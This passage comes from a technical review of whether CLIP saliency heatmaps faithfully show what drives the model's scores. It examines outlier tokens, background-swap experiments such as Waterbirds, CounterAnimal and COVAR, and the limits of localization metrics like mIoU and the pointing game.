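This weakens an argument that several segmentation researchers have based on attention alone. *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Yan and Kang, 2025) reports that from block 6 of ViT-B/16, a few patches attract attention from all the others. Their attention pattern resembles the class token's, so the paper suggests that these patches may encode properties of the whole image. *DeCLIP* (2025) reports a similar shift after layer 7 and suggests that the background tokens may act as "proxies" for the class token.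 But attention doesn't measure how much information the class token gets from these tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that in larger vision-language models, removing such a token changes the attention map but barely changes the answers.

### Outliers that move while the pixels stay the same

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches have identical pixels in both crops, and only their grid positions and the strip at the edge differ. The outliers still moved, often to quite different places.

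To measure this, they calculated how far, in patches, the class token's attention in one crop would have to move to match its attention in the other. In OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, the average distance was 5.39 for outlier tokens and 2.50 for the rest. In ViT-L/14, it was 4.41 and 1.33. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a map with only a few points changes a lot when one of them moves. Still, if the same square of grass is an outlier in one crop but not in the other, a hot spot there can't depend on the grass alone.

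Ro and colleagues also separated features that stay in place between crops from features that move. The moving features were much stronger in outlier tokens. They removed each group separately from the patch tokens of ViT-B/16 and trained a new classifier on what remained. Accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% to 75.5%, when they removed the moving features, and fell to 64.9% when they removed the stable ones. In a higher-resolution model, removing the stable features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the remaining features must have contained plenty of information about the category. These results measure a new classifier's accuracy rather than the CLIP score, but they fit the view that image-wide information is present in the tokens and often dispensable.

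### The empty-text test

The empty-text maps that Li and colleagues drew in 2023 are evidence on whether a highlighted background reflects context for a particular prompt. The noise in them, mostly spots at unexpected positions, looked very similar to the noise in maps for real category names. On PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with labelled regions, the maps for real names differed less on average from the empty-text map than from a map of zeros.

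The visual comparison is more persuasive than the measurement. Each map runs from 0 to 1, so two maps will usually be closer to each other than to zero, even if they are unrelated. For two maps of independent random values, the average difference is about 0.33, while the average distance from zero is 0.5. A map from a different photograph would have been a better baseline than zero.

CLIP's text encoder may explain why maps for different texts are similar. Every text begins with a start marker and ends with an end marker, whose final state becomes the text embedding. Lee and Choi found that in the last layer the end marker puts 0.68 of its attention on the start marker and only 0.14 on the words describing the object. Tokens in this encoder attend only to earlier ones, so the start marker's state is the same for every text. All text embeddings may therefore share a large component, and so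 may their maps. This explanation would fail if the start marker has small values, as the image outliers do. Lee and Choi also found that patches on the named object rank low in similarity to the class token, so part of the inversion appears without any text.

Suppose a grass patch has a similarity of 0.25 to "horse" and 0.24 to the empty text, while a horse patch has 0.10 and 0.04. The map for "horse" highlights the grass, even though the word adds only 0.01 to the similarity there, compared with 0.06 on the horse. The grass would be highlighted in nearly every map, so its high score here doesn't show that CLIP uses the field to recognise horses.

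A weaker claim is still consistent with the test, because background that raises the score for every text equally is part of the raw CLIP score. The small part of the background's contribution that depends on the prompt could also include real context. Finding it requires comparing prompts, which is the idea behind repairs that subtract shared features.

### Separating the token from its pixels

A heatmap can correctly show which token the class token gets information from but misidentify the pixels that supplied it. An experimenter can check for this by blocking attention to the highlighted token without changing the image, then restoring attention and replacing the pixels beneath the token, for example with plain tarmac, and comparing how much each change affects the score.

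| Blocking the token | Replacing its pixels | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Little change | The token holds information from elsewhere in the image |
| Score falls | Score falls | The pixels matter, and the network reads them through this token |
| Little change | Score falls | The pixels matter, but their information takes another route |
| Little change | Little change | The map is wrong, or other tokens hold the same information |

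The results on outliers suggest starting the blocking after the outliers have formed, since a substitute may otherwise form. They also suggest keeping the token's attention weight and replacing its value with the average value over many images. The score should then change only if the token held something specific to this image. Deleting the token from the softmax would increase the other weights, which might change the score by itself. If the token had 60% of the class token's attention, every other weight would become two and a half times as large. Setting the value to zero avoids this but removes the constant that the network needs.

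Replacing the pixels may move the outliers, since even a one-patch shift can do so. The experimenter should check that the outlier is still in place, or keep it there using the neurons that Jiang and colleagues found. Repeating both changes on randomly chosen patches would give a baseline for how much the score changes. When a whole field is red, the experimenter should change all its tokens together, because several of them may hold the same information.

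An experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes close to the pixel half of this test. Text written on an object can fool CLIP. For example, it may classify a dog as a pizza if "pizza" is written across the dog. On about 1,000 photographs with such text, OpenAI's CLIP was fooled 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the patches with the writing, this fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). The pixels beneath an outlier thus have little influence on the result. The outliers in this experiment were placed deliberately, but natural ones form on plain patches, which contain even less information that could be lost.

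The pixels beneath CLIP's outlier tokens hardly matter, and replacing the tokens' contents with a constant doesn't lower ImageNet accuracy. This is evidence against the score relying heavily on a summary of the image stored in those tokens, but it doesn't rule that out, because individual scores can change while accuracy over thousands of images stays the same. Ordinary background tokens, which cover far more of a typical heatmap, could also hold information that the class token uses.

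### Whether a map of tokens is any use

Even if the full test showed that a grass token feeds information about the horse into the score, one could object that the heatmap is faithful only in a technical sense. Most people take a red patch on a photograph to mean that what is visible there matters to the score. Someone who cropped out the red grass and found that the score hadn't changed would reasonably conclude that the map was misleading.

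People who study or modify the network may still want to know the token's position, even if the grass itself doesn't matter. Jiang and colleagues had to know which tokens were outliers before they could use them against misleading text, and Lu and colleagues used the same kind of knowledge to reduce the computation that attention requires.

Both sides have a point, and the heatmaps mislead largely because they draw a map of tokens on top of a photograph. A plain grid, labelled as showing where the class token gets its information, would be less likely to mislead. But that label would be wrong for the patch-text similarity map, because the score doesn't use the final patch tokens. A map of those tokens could at best highlight the right place, but not because they contributed to the score.

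## Evidence from changing the background on how much CLIP uses context

Changing an image's background and running CLIP again can show whether CLIP uses context, without relying on a heatmap. Since 2022, researchers have pasted animals onto new scenery, covered the scenery with noise or grey paint, and redrawn it with image generators. These changes often alter CLIP's answer, so CLIP does use context. Researchers still dispute how much, partly because most of these experiments record only whether CLIP's answers are correct, not its scores.

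### Birds on land and water

Waterbirds is a benchmark made of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 2022, Ranasinghe and colleagues tested three models that had not been trained on the benchmark: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP they had trained themselves, and their max-pooled model.

| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
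|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Their own CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Their max-pooled model | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

OpenAI's CLIP was 18.2 points less accurate on waterbirds when they were shown on land, and 8.6 points less accurate on landbirds when they were shown on water. Every picture in the benchmark is a collage, so crude edges and odd lighting should affect accuracy about equally on both backgrounds. The drop in accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence that CLIP uses context.

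The max-pooled model lost only 2 to 4 points, and its patch features match objects much better than CLIP's do. This could support the original heatmaps by suggesting that inverted maps and reliance on scenery occur together, but the model's pretrained encoders could also explain the smaller loss.

Results on Waterbirds vary a lot between studies. Researchers usually report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports 51.3% for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs. The models differ, but the prompts may matter too. Rubinstein and colleagues compared each image with the names of bird species, then sorted the best-matching species into waterbirds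 and landbirds. A prompt containing "waterbird" could match a lake just because of the "water" in the word, and a heatmap that highlighted the lake would then be faithful for that prompt.

Rubinstein and colleagues painted everything outside the bird grey and cropped the picture to the bird. This raised worst-case accuracy on this benchmark from 83.6% to 96.0%, eliminating most of the remaining errors.

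The measured effect of a misleading background varies widely across other datasets. On ImageNet-9, which places objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from unrelated categories, the same CLIP model was right 91.9% of the time. On ImageNet-D, which uses synthetic images such as plates in a swimming pool, it was right 17.6% of the time, and up to 68.0% with the background removed. Accuracy depends on how many categories the model must choose between and how similar they are, so none of these numbers is a general measure of how much CLIP uses context.

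### Noise in the scenery

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, kept the background and added random noise to it. To choose the regions, they took the five most important internal features for each category from a separate network trained on ImageNet. Paid online workers judged that 630 of these 5,000 features showed something other than part of the object. The researchers used a map of where a feature was active to decide where to add the noise.

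One of the background features belonged to the loggerhead, a sea turtle. On the 65 loggerhead images where that feature was strongest, noise reduced the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 84.6% to 30.8%. A ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet labels lost 30.8 points on its own test of the same feature, and a ResNet-50 lost 73.8, so CLIP isn't the only model with this kind of dependence. CLIP's accuracy fell from 67.7% to zero for the three-toed sloth, but by only 3 points for police vans.

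These examples come from categories with a known background feature, and from the images where that feature is most prominent, so they can't represent ordinary photographs. The same study tested about 227,000 images from 985 categories. On these, CLIP ViT-B/32 had an accuracy of 73.1% without noise, 65.4% with noise around the object and 55.8% with noise on it. By this measure, the object mattered more than twice as much as its surroundings. Singla and colleagues first enlarged each object mask by about 30 pixels on every side, so the background closest to the object didn't count as surroundings.

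They nonetheless describe CLIP's vision transformers as highly susceptible to background features. Their reason is a measure called relative core sensitivity, which adjusts for how well a model copes with noise in general:

RCS = (A_around − A_on) / (2 · min(Ā, 1 − Ā))

A_around is the accuracy with noise around the object, A_on is the accuracy with noise on it, and Ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the difference of 9.6 points out of a possible 78.8 gives 0.12, the lowest value among 42 models. The ordinary ViT-B/32 scored 0.18. *From What to How* (2025), however, found CLIP more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. It measured how well a model separates images of a class from distractors that share a misleading feature,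 so both findings can be true.

Noise is also an imperfect way to remove context. A slightly grainy beach is still recognisable, so CLIP may keep using it. But noise in the background patches can also affect the object's tokens through self-attention, so accuracy could fall even if the beach had never helped.

### The dispute over CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal (2024) uses real photographs, which avoids both collage and noise. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal in two parts, one showing each animal in its typical habitat and the other showing it against an uncommon background, such as a polar bear on grass. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is 15.0 points less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds than on the typical ones. The CounterAnimal paper attributes gaps like this to the backgrounds.

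But real photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A polar bear on grass may also be further away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. Agarwal and colleagues add that the creators divided the images by CLIP's own accuracy. If so, pictures that are hard for any reason would tend to end up in the hard part, and the gap would partly reflect how the creators chose the images.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the backgrounds. They outlined the objects in each picture with a segmentation model, painted everything outside the chosen object grey, cropped the picture to that object and enlarged it. If the backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have disappeared, but it only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. For some other CLIP models, the gap barely changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another. They conclude that background is a factor but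 perhaps not the main one, and that the animals in the uncommon part may be harder to recognise.

Their preferred method of choosing the object picks whichever outlined region gives the correct category the highest probability, which could sometimes be background, such as a patch of snow. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, it picked something other than the bird only five times. When they chose the region without using the correct answer, the gap was 8.8 points, nearly the same as with the preferred method.

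Cropping is a more serious complication because it changes the animal's size as well as its background. If the animals on uncommon backgrounds are smaller, enlarging them would close part of the gap, and the background would account for less than the 6.5 points. Imperfect outlines could instead make 6.5 points an underestimate by leaving some of the background in. With a weaker segmentation method, the gap shrank only to 12.7 points.

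They also report that the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points in AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also accepts an object mask. This evidence is weaker because AlphaCLIP still receives the background as input.

A defender of CounterAnimal could accept these results and still point out that 6.5 points is a substantial effect. The experiment undermines using the whole gap to measure context use, but it is also some of the better evidence that CLIP uses context in ordinary photographs.

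### How CCI measures the importance of a region

Agarwal and colleagues use their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), to try to sort CLIP's individual mistakes by cause. CCI blocks attention to one cluster of similar patch tokens at a time, and their examples use seven clusters per image. To block a cluster, CCI sets the raw attention scores for its patches to minus infinity before the softmax, in every layer and head, so that no token can attend to them.

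If s is the original CLIP score and sₖ is the score with cluster k blocked, the cluster's importance is its share of all the drops:

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Suppose the horse photograph scores 0.28. Blocking the horse lowers the score to 0.20, blocking the grass lowers it to 0.26, and blocking the sky leaves it at 0.28. The drops are 0.08, 0.02 and 0, so the horse gets 80% of the importance, the grass 20% and the sky none. CCI colours all the patches in a cluster according to that cluster's share.

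CCI is a better guide to dependence than a similarity map because it changes the network and measures the effect on the score, but it has limitations. Drops of 0.008, 0.002 and 0 would produce exactly the same map as much larger drops in the same proportions, although the score would hardly depend on any of the three regions. Two clusters that provide the same clue can both look unimportant, because blocking one leaves the other available. Blocking some patches also increases the attention that the rest receive.

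CCI can't fully separate context use from information stored in background tokens either, since blocking a patch hides both its image content and anything the network stores there. But the blocking starts in the first layer, before the network has stored anything, so the network may be able to store information in other positions instead. A drop therefore probably reflects mostly the image content of the blocked patches.

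### Counting background-driven errors

To classify a mistake, Agarwal and colleagues draw the CCI map for the category that CLIP wrongly predicted. They compare the map with object and background masks from GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines things named in a text prompt. If the map mainly overlaps the background, they call the error background-driven. For the other errors, they use GPT-4o to assess whether the right and wrong categories look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

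They report background-driven errors of 9.1% on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. Confusions between similar categories make up 46.6% and 60.4%.

The paper doesn't say what these are percentages of, but they must be percentages of the mistakes, not of all images. The two kinds of error on CounterAnimal add up to 67.1%, while ViT-B/16 misclassifies only 32.1% of the images in the easy part and 46.6% in the hard part.

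Agarwal and colleagues stress that the background-driven share of errors is almost the same in the easy part (6.23%) and the hard part (7.26%). Multiplied by the error rates, these shares amount to 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this count, background-driven errors explain about 1.4 points of a 14.5-point gap, or roughly a tenth. Rubinstein and colleagues closed more than two-fifths of a similar gap by removing the background. They used a larger CLIP model and also cropped the pictures, which may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the error labels miss a common way in which context matters.

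In a hypothetical example, a polar bear on snow scores 0.30 for "polar bear", including 0.04 from the snow, and 0.27 for "brown bear". On dirt, the "polar bear" score loses the snow's contribution and drops to 0.26, so CLIP chooses "brown bear". Although the change of background caused this mistake, the CCI map for "brown bear" would probably highlight the animal, and the mistake would be classified as a confusion between similar animals. The method tends to miss mistakes caused by the absence of a helpful background, though it can detect a background that suggests the wrong answer.

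The masks also make context look less important. The prompt for GroundedSAM includes the words "foreground objects" so that distracting objects count as foreground. If CLIP mistook a dog for a horse because of a saddle on the ground nearby, the saddle would count as foreground, even though it lies outside the animal.

Using the labels as evidence about heatmaps is also circular, because they depend on CCI's own heatmaps. If CLIP's similarity maps replaced CCI's, many more errors would look background-driven. CCI does well in deletion tests, and GroundedSAM's outlines have an average overlap of 0.93 with the masks of an ImageNet segmentation dataset. But the 9.1% still shouldn't be used as independent evidence that other maps overstate the background.

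The figure also doesn't cover correct answers, so it is consistent with CLIP using context heavily, as long as the context usually suggests the right answer.

### COVAR: the same object on twenty backgrounds

In work presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR (short for "controlled variants") to separate the effect of background from other sources of difficulty. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to redraw each one with 20 backgrounds, including a savanna, a living room, a railway track and a crowded market. ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 images than on the originals.

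The effect varied widely by category. Chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes showed little or no decline, while the decline for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels exceeded 50 points. The effect also depended on the model. The decline for barn spiders was about 80% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and only about 20% with ViT-B/16.

The large loss for water ouzels supports the CCI map that highlighted the water around one of these birds, so a map that highlights background can be right about what CLIP uses. The swap result for that same photograph would be stronger evidence.

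Some of the 23.8 points may come from the editing. Emu2 was instructed to change only the background, but an image generator can also smooth a slug's texture or alter a lizard's head. Unlike Waterbirds, this test compares edited pictures with untouched photographs. A fairer test would compare edited pictures with each other, such as the same zebra redrawn on a savanna and in a living room, so that both are edited but only one loses the usual context.

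Agarwal and colleagues then also changed the object's viewpoint, size and orientation. Some results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are below. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| COVAR images | Wrong answers | Background-driven share of wrong answers | Background-driven share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| New background and viewpoint | 73.9% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
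| New background and smaller object | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint raised the error rate almost as much as shrinking the object did, but it hardly changed the background-driven share. This supports their point that lower accuracy alone doesn't show reliance on the background.

But the top row is hard to reconcile with the way they classify errors. New backgrounds lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while background-driven errors amount to only 7.5% of the images. The method therefore assigned at least 16 points of the loss to other causes, even though the edits were meant to change only the background. Either the editing damaged the objects, or many mistakes were like the polar bear's, where CLIP no longer had the animal's usual surroundings to help identify it, and probably both happened. The published shares can't show how much each contributed.

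For small objects, the highest background-driven share was 50.7%, in a ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp, another large collection of image-text pairs. To shrink an object, Agarwal and colleagues placed the picture on a canvas up to eight times larger and had another image generator fill in the surroundings. If the factor applies to each side, the original picture is only 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, less than two patches in ViT-B/16, which leaves CLIP very little of the object to recognise. In one of their examples, CLIP labelled a shrunken elephant near a railway track a "freight car". This shows reliance on the scenery, but in a picture that was mostly scenery.

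### From accuracy to the score

A heatmap explains one category's score, but accuracy depends on the scores of all competing categories, so accuracy can change a lot when that one score changes little. If "horse" leads "donkey" by 0.005, a background that favours "donkey" by 0.01 changes the answer, even though the horse may still contribute most of the "horse" score. A 50-point loss of accuracy for water ouzels therefore doesn't mean that the water contributed half the score.

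Zaazou and Thomas examined the image embeddings directly by pasting objects from COCO onto photographs of places. They compared the embedding of each composite, v_ab, with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone, v_a, and the background alone, v_b. Across 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity between v_ab and v_a + v_b was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16, compared with 0.66 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. They conclude that CLIP represents a scene roughly as object plus background.

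If that were exactly true, the score would also split in two:

s = (v_a · t + v_b · t) / ‖v_a + v_b‖

Here t is the text embedding, and all three embeddings have length 1. Any background would contribute to the score, including a car park behind a horse. Context would help recognition only when the background matched the right text better than it matched the competing texts.

However, a high cosine such as 0.82 doesn't show that the embedding includes the background, because an encoder that ignored the background completely could score as high. Such an encoder would give the composite the same embedding as the object alone. If c is the cosine between the object and background embeddings, it would score √((1 + c)/2) on this measure, which is 0.87 when c is 0.5 and 0.71 when c is zero.

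Their averaging experiment is more convincing. They pasted the same object onto random backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. As they added backgrounds, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of background scenes. This would be expected if each embedding contained some information about its own background that averaging removed. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the score for the object's name came from that information.

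### Whether context use can explain inverted maps

If context use explained an inverted heatmap, the background would have to contribute more per patch than the object, and its lead in total contribution would usually be even larger because it usually covers more patches. The experiments show little sign of this in ordinary cases. OpenAI's CLIP still recognised 70.1% of waterbirds on land, noise on objects did more than twice as much damage as noise around them, and chimpanzees remained recognisable on nearly any background.

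CLIP's use of context varies. It is strong for water ouzels, weak for chimpanzees and stronger when objects are small. The inversion is much more regular, and Li and colleagues found it on average for every dataset and every CLIP backbone they tested in 2022. Context use alone is therefore a poor explanation for the average inversion, though it may explain individual maps or add to the inversion in pictures with small objects.

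One weakness of this argument is that the heatmap results are averages over whole datasets, so maps for chimpanzees could mostly highlight the animal while maps for ouzels favoured the background so strongly that the overall average did too. Another is that a background contribution that raises the score for every text equally doesn't change accuracy. Replacing one scene with another might not reveal that contribution either, if the new scene contributed just as much.

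COVAR could test this more directly. For each of its 33 categories, a researcher could measure how inverted the heatmaps are on the original images and how far the CLIP score falls on new backgrounds. If context use causes the inversion, water ouzels and slugs should have some of the most inverted maps and chimpanzees some of the least inverted. If the maps are about equally inverted in all three, the cause is more likely to be the way CLIP forms its patch tokens.

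## What overlap with object masks and the pointing game measure

Most papers that fix background highlighting evaluate their heatmaps with an object mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the named object. A heatmap scores well if its heat falls inside the mask. Researchers calculate this in several ways, but always from the heatmap and the mask alone. They don't run CLIP again after making the heatmap, so the result can't show whether the highlighted pixels affect the CLIP score.

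### Four measures on a nine-patch heatmap

Suppose a heatmap has nine patches, with sky in the top row, a horse in the middle row and grass at the bottom:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Horse | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Let Mᵢ be the heat at patch i, and let G be the set of patches in the mask (here, the three horse patches).

**Intersection over union (IoU)** needs a threshold τ, which turns the heatmap into a region H containing every patch with Mᵢ ≥ τ. It then compares that region with the mask:

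IoU = |H ∩ G| / |H ∪ G|

With τ at 0.5, H contains six patches, one of which is on the horse. H and G together cover eight patches, so the IoU is 1/8, or 0.125. Averaging over images and categories gives the mIoU.

**Score contrast** needs no threshold:

SC = mean of Mᵢ over G − mean of Mᵢ outside G

The horse patches average 0.3 and the other patches 0.7, so the contrast is −0.4, usually written as −40. The mSC averages this contrast over the images in each category and then over categories. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 because mIoU can't show that a map is inverted or how strongly the object stands out.

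**The pointing game** uses only the hottest point. It comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which calculated the accuracy for each category and then averaged:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

In the example, the hottest patch is in the sky, so the map counts as a miss. The 2016 paper also counted points within 15 pixels of the object as hits, to avoid penalizing coarse maps that were only seven positions across.

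**The energy version** of the pointing game, from *Score-CAM* (2019), is the share of all heat that falls on the object:

energy = (sum of Mᵢ over G) / (sum of all Mᵢ)

The horse has 0.9 of the map's total heat of 5.1, or 18%. If the heat were spread evenly, the horse would have 33%, because it fills 33% of the picture. *Score-CAM* used bounding boxes instead of masks and left out images in which the object filled more than half the picture.

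Using the mask itself as the heatmap would give a perfect result on all four measures for any model, including an untrained one.

### How researchers choose the threshold

The example map's IoU is 0.33 at a threshold of 0, 0.125 at 0.5, and 0 at 0.6. The choice of threshold can therefore affect the IoU as much as the choice of heatmap method.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) studied methods that learn to find objects from image labels alone. Many earlier papers had used one fixed threshold for every method, often 0.2, although the best value depends on the data and the network. Others had tuned the threshold, sometimes on the test images. Choe and colleagues gave six methods the same labelled images for tuning and used the best threshold for each. The five newer methods showed no major improvement over the oldest, CAM (class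 activation mapping). Much of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2019 had come from differences in thresholds and tuning.

A poorly chosen threshold can make a good heatmap score badly. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM located the bird in 69.9% of bird photographs when the threshold was chosen on the test set, but in only 28.0% when it was chosen on separate validation images with one kind of automatically generated box. When the validation images had true boxes, the drop was less than a point (from 70.4% to 69.5%).

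Researchers can also choose a threshold without a mask. For two of their datasets, Chen and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates the heatmap's high values from its low ones.

In 2022, Li and colleagues did nearly the opposite. For each image, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that best matched that image's mask. This keeps an unsuitable threshold from lowering any method's score. However, the score is then the best overlap a map can achieve when the threshold is chosen using the mask, which someone reading a CLIP heatmap usually doesn't have.

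The search can also give an inverted map a score that doesn't reflect where the heat was. In the nine-patch example, the best threshold is zero, which highlights the whole picture, so the IoU of 0.33 is just the horse's share of the image.

### CLIP's scores before and after CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery changes the attention layers used to draw the heatmap and subtracts features that different texts share. In 2023, Li and colleagues compared its maps with the original patch-text similarity maps on four datasets, using two ResNet and three vision-transformer versions of CLIP. The table gives the range across the five versions.

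| Dataset | Original mIoU (%) | Original mSC | CLIP Surgery mIoU (%) | CLIP Surgery mSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 27.9 to 28.2 | −26.5 to −18.3 | 59.2 to 66.1 | 28.3 to 43.3 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 17.2 to 18.1 | −27.9 to −19.9 | 51.1 to 55.8 | 34.9 to 44.6 |
| PASCAL Context | 15.6 to 17.5 | −20.3 to −9.9 | 38.0 to 46.3 | 28.1 to 34.3 |
| COCO 2017 | 9.6 to 10.7 | −27.5 to −17.3 | 29.2 to 37.7 | 31.4 to 35.5 |

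The original mSC is negative and the repaired mSC positive in all 20 combinations. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, mIoU rose from 27.9% to 62.4% and mSC from −18.8 to 36.5.

The mIoU of the original maps hardly depends on the version of CLIP. On ImageNet-S50, the five results lie within about a third of a point of each other, although mSC varies by eight points. The likely reason is the threshold search. The 2023 figures for the original maps are close to those from 2022, so they probably come from the same kind of search. If the search often ended by highlighting nearly the whole picture, the mIoU would mostly reflect the size of the objects, which is the same for every model. An mIoU of 28% would then be roughly what a blank map gets, and only the mSC would show that the maps are inverted.

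The table is strong evidence that CLIP Surgery's maps separate objects from backgrounds much better. That could be because they follow the CLIP score more closely, or only because they look more like masks.

### Flipping the map

The flipped map that Li and colleagues tried in 2022, RCLIP (Reversed CLIP), helps to separate these possibilities:

M′ = 1 − M

In the nine-patch example, the sky's 1.0 becomes 0.0 and the horse's 0.0 becomes 1.0. Every measure improves:

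| Measure | Original map | Flipped map |
|---|---|---|
| IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| IoU at the best threshold | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Score contrast | −40 | +40 |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Share of heat on the horse | 18% | 54% |

The change in score contrast follows from the formula. Flipping turns an average of 0.3 on the horse into 0.7 and an average of 0.7 elsewhere into 0.3, so the difference keeps its size and changes its sign. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, mSC accordingly went from −26.5 to +26.5, and mIoU rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. (In the 2023 comparison, the ViT-B/16 figures are −18.8 and +16.1. Flipping the same maps can't produce that pair, so the two figures must come from slightly different settings.)

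The gain is large by the standards of this research. CLIP Surgery reached 66.1% with the same ResNet-50, so the flip alone achieved more than two-thirds of that method's improvement in mIoU. The flipped map reached 48.0% with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S50, outperforming two far more elaborate methods. Bi-Modal, which combines gradients with attention weights, reached 43.4%, and pLRP, which traces the score back through the network layer by layer, reached 46.8%.

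But the flip adds no information about CLIP, because anyone who has one map can calculate the other. If the original map had correctly ranked the patches by how much they raised the score, the flipped map would rank them backwards, and its mIoU and mSC would still improve by the same amount. A large gain in overlap therefore can't be evidence that a map has become more faithful.

For many images, the flipped map may well be closer to the truth, in that it agrees better with the contributions to the class token that Liu and colleagues measured. The evidence for this comes from those measurements rather than from overlap with object masks, because the flipped map would have scored higher against the masks whatever the measurements had shown.

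Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar gap in a brain tumour classifier. They trained it to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when a scan was flipped or cropped. Pointing-game accuracy on the tumours rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of heat inside them rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Of three faithfulness tests that remove or restore parts of the scan, one favoured the new model, one favoured the old, and one was a tie. The differences were small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and the training changed the model as well as its maps. The study is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness stayed the same, but it shows that better localization needn't bring a clear gain in faithfulness.

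### Why the measures disagree with each other

Zhao and colleagues compared CLIP Surgery with their own Grad-ECLIP on ImageNet-S, which has masks for 12,419 images in 919 categories. All maps below are for ViT-B/16. Average precision ranks pixels by heat and combines the results at all thresholds.

| Method | Pointing game | Energy version | Average precision | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
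| CLIP Surgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.287 |
| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.331 |

CLIP Surgery has the best mask IoU, and Grad-ECLIP does much better on the other three scores. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery puts high values on nearly all of the object, which helps it fill the mask, but also puts more of them outside the object. The last row supports this explanation. Removing Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights, the "loosened" attention weights, spreads the heatmap over more of the object and its surroundings, which raises mask IoU and lowers the other three scores.

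In the nine-patch example, the measures can disagree widely. A map with all its heat on one horse patch is a hit in the pointing game and has 100% of its energy on the horse. But it covers only a third of the horse, so its IoU is 0.33, the same as for a map that highlights the whole picture. If CLIP recognised the horse from its head alone, a map highlighting only the head could be completely faithful and still get a low IoU because it leaves out the legs.

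Zhao and colleagues' mask IoU for CLIP Surgery, 34.7%, is also far below the 62.4% that Li and colleagues reported for the same version of CLIP. The two papers used different images and evidently chose thresholds differently too. Zhao and colleagues report a mask IoU of 0.1% for plain attention maps. Searching for the best threshold would have given a higher score, if only by highlighting the whole picture. Figures for mask overlap from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers chose thresholds in the same way.

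The pointing game and overlap measures already disagreed in the 2016 paper that introduced the pointing game, which proposed two versions of its own method. On PASCAL VOC 2007, using the GoogleNet network, the version that subtracts a map of evidence against the category scored 85.1% in the pointing game, against 79.3% for the plain version. But on a test that required a box around the whole object, it failed 57.0% of the time, against 38.7% for the plain version. *READ* (2026), which covers heatmaps for video models, likewise found that one method hit the object more often while another put a larger share of its heat on the object.

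Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed central guess that uses neither the model nor the image can do well on some of these tests, and sometimes score higher than a heatmap method. In the 2016 pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, slightly more than one of the heatmap methods tested (68.1%). On COCO, which has crowded scenes, it scored only 27.7%. For boxes on ImageNet-v2, Chen and colleagues cite a score of 52.5% for a fixed blob in the centre, while Grad-CAM maps of a CLIP ResNet reached 38.9% in their own tests on those images.

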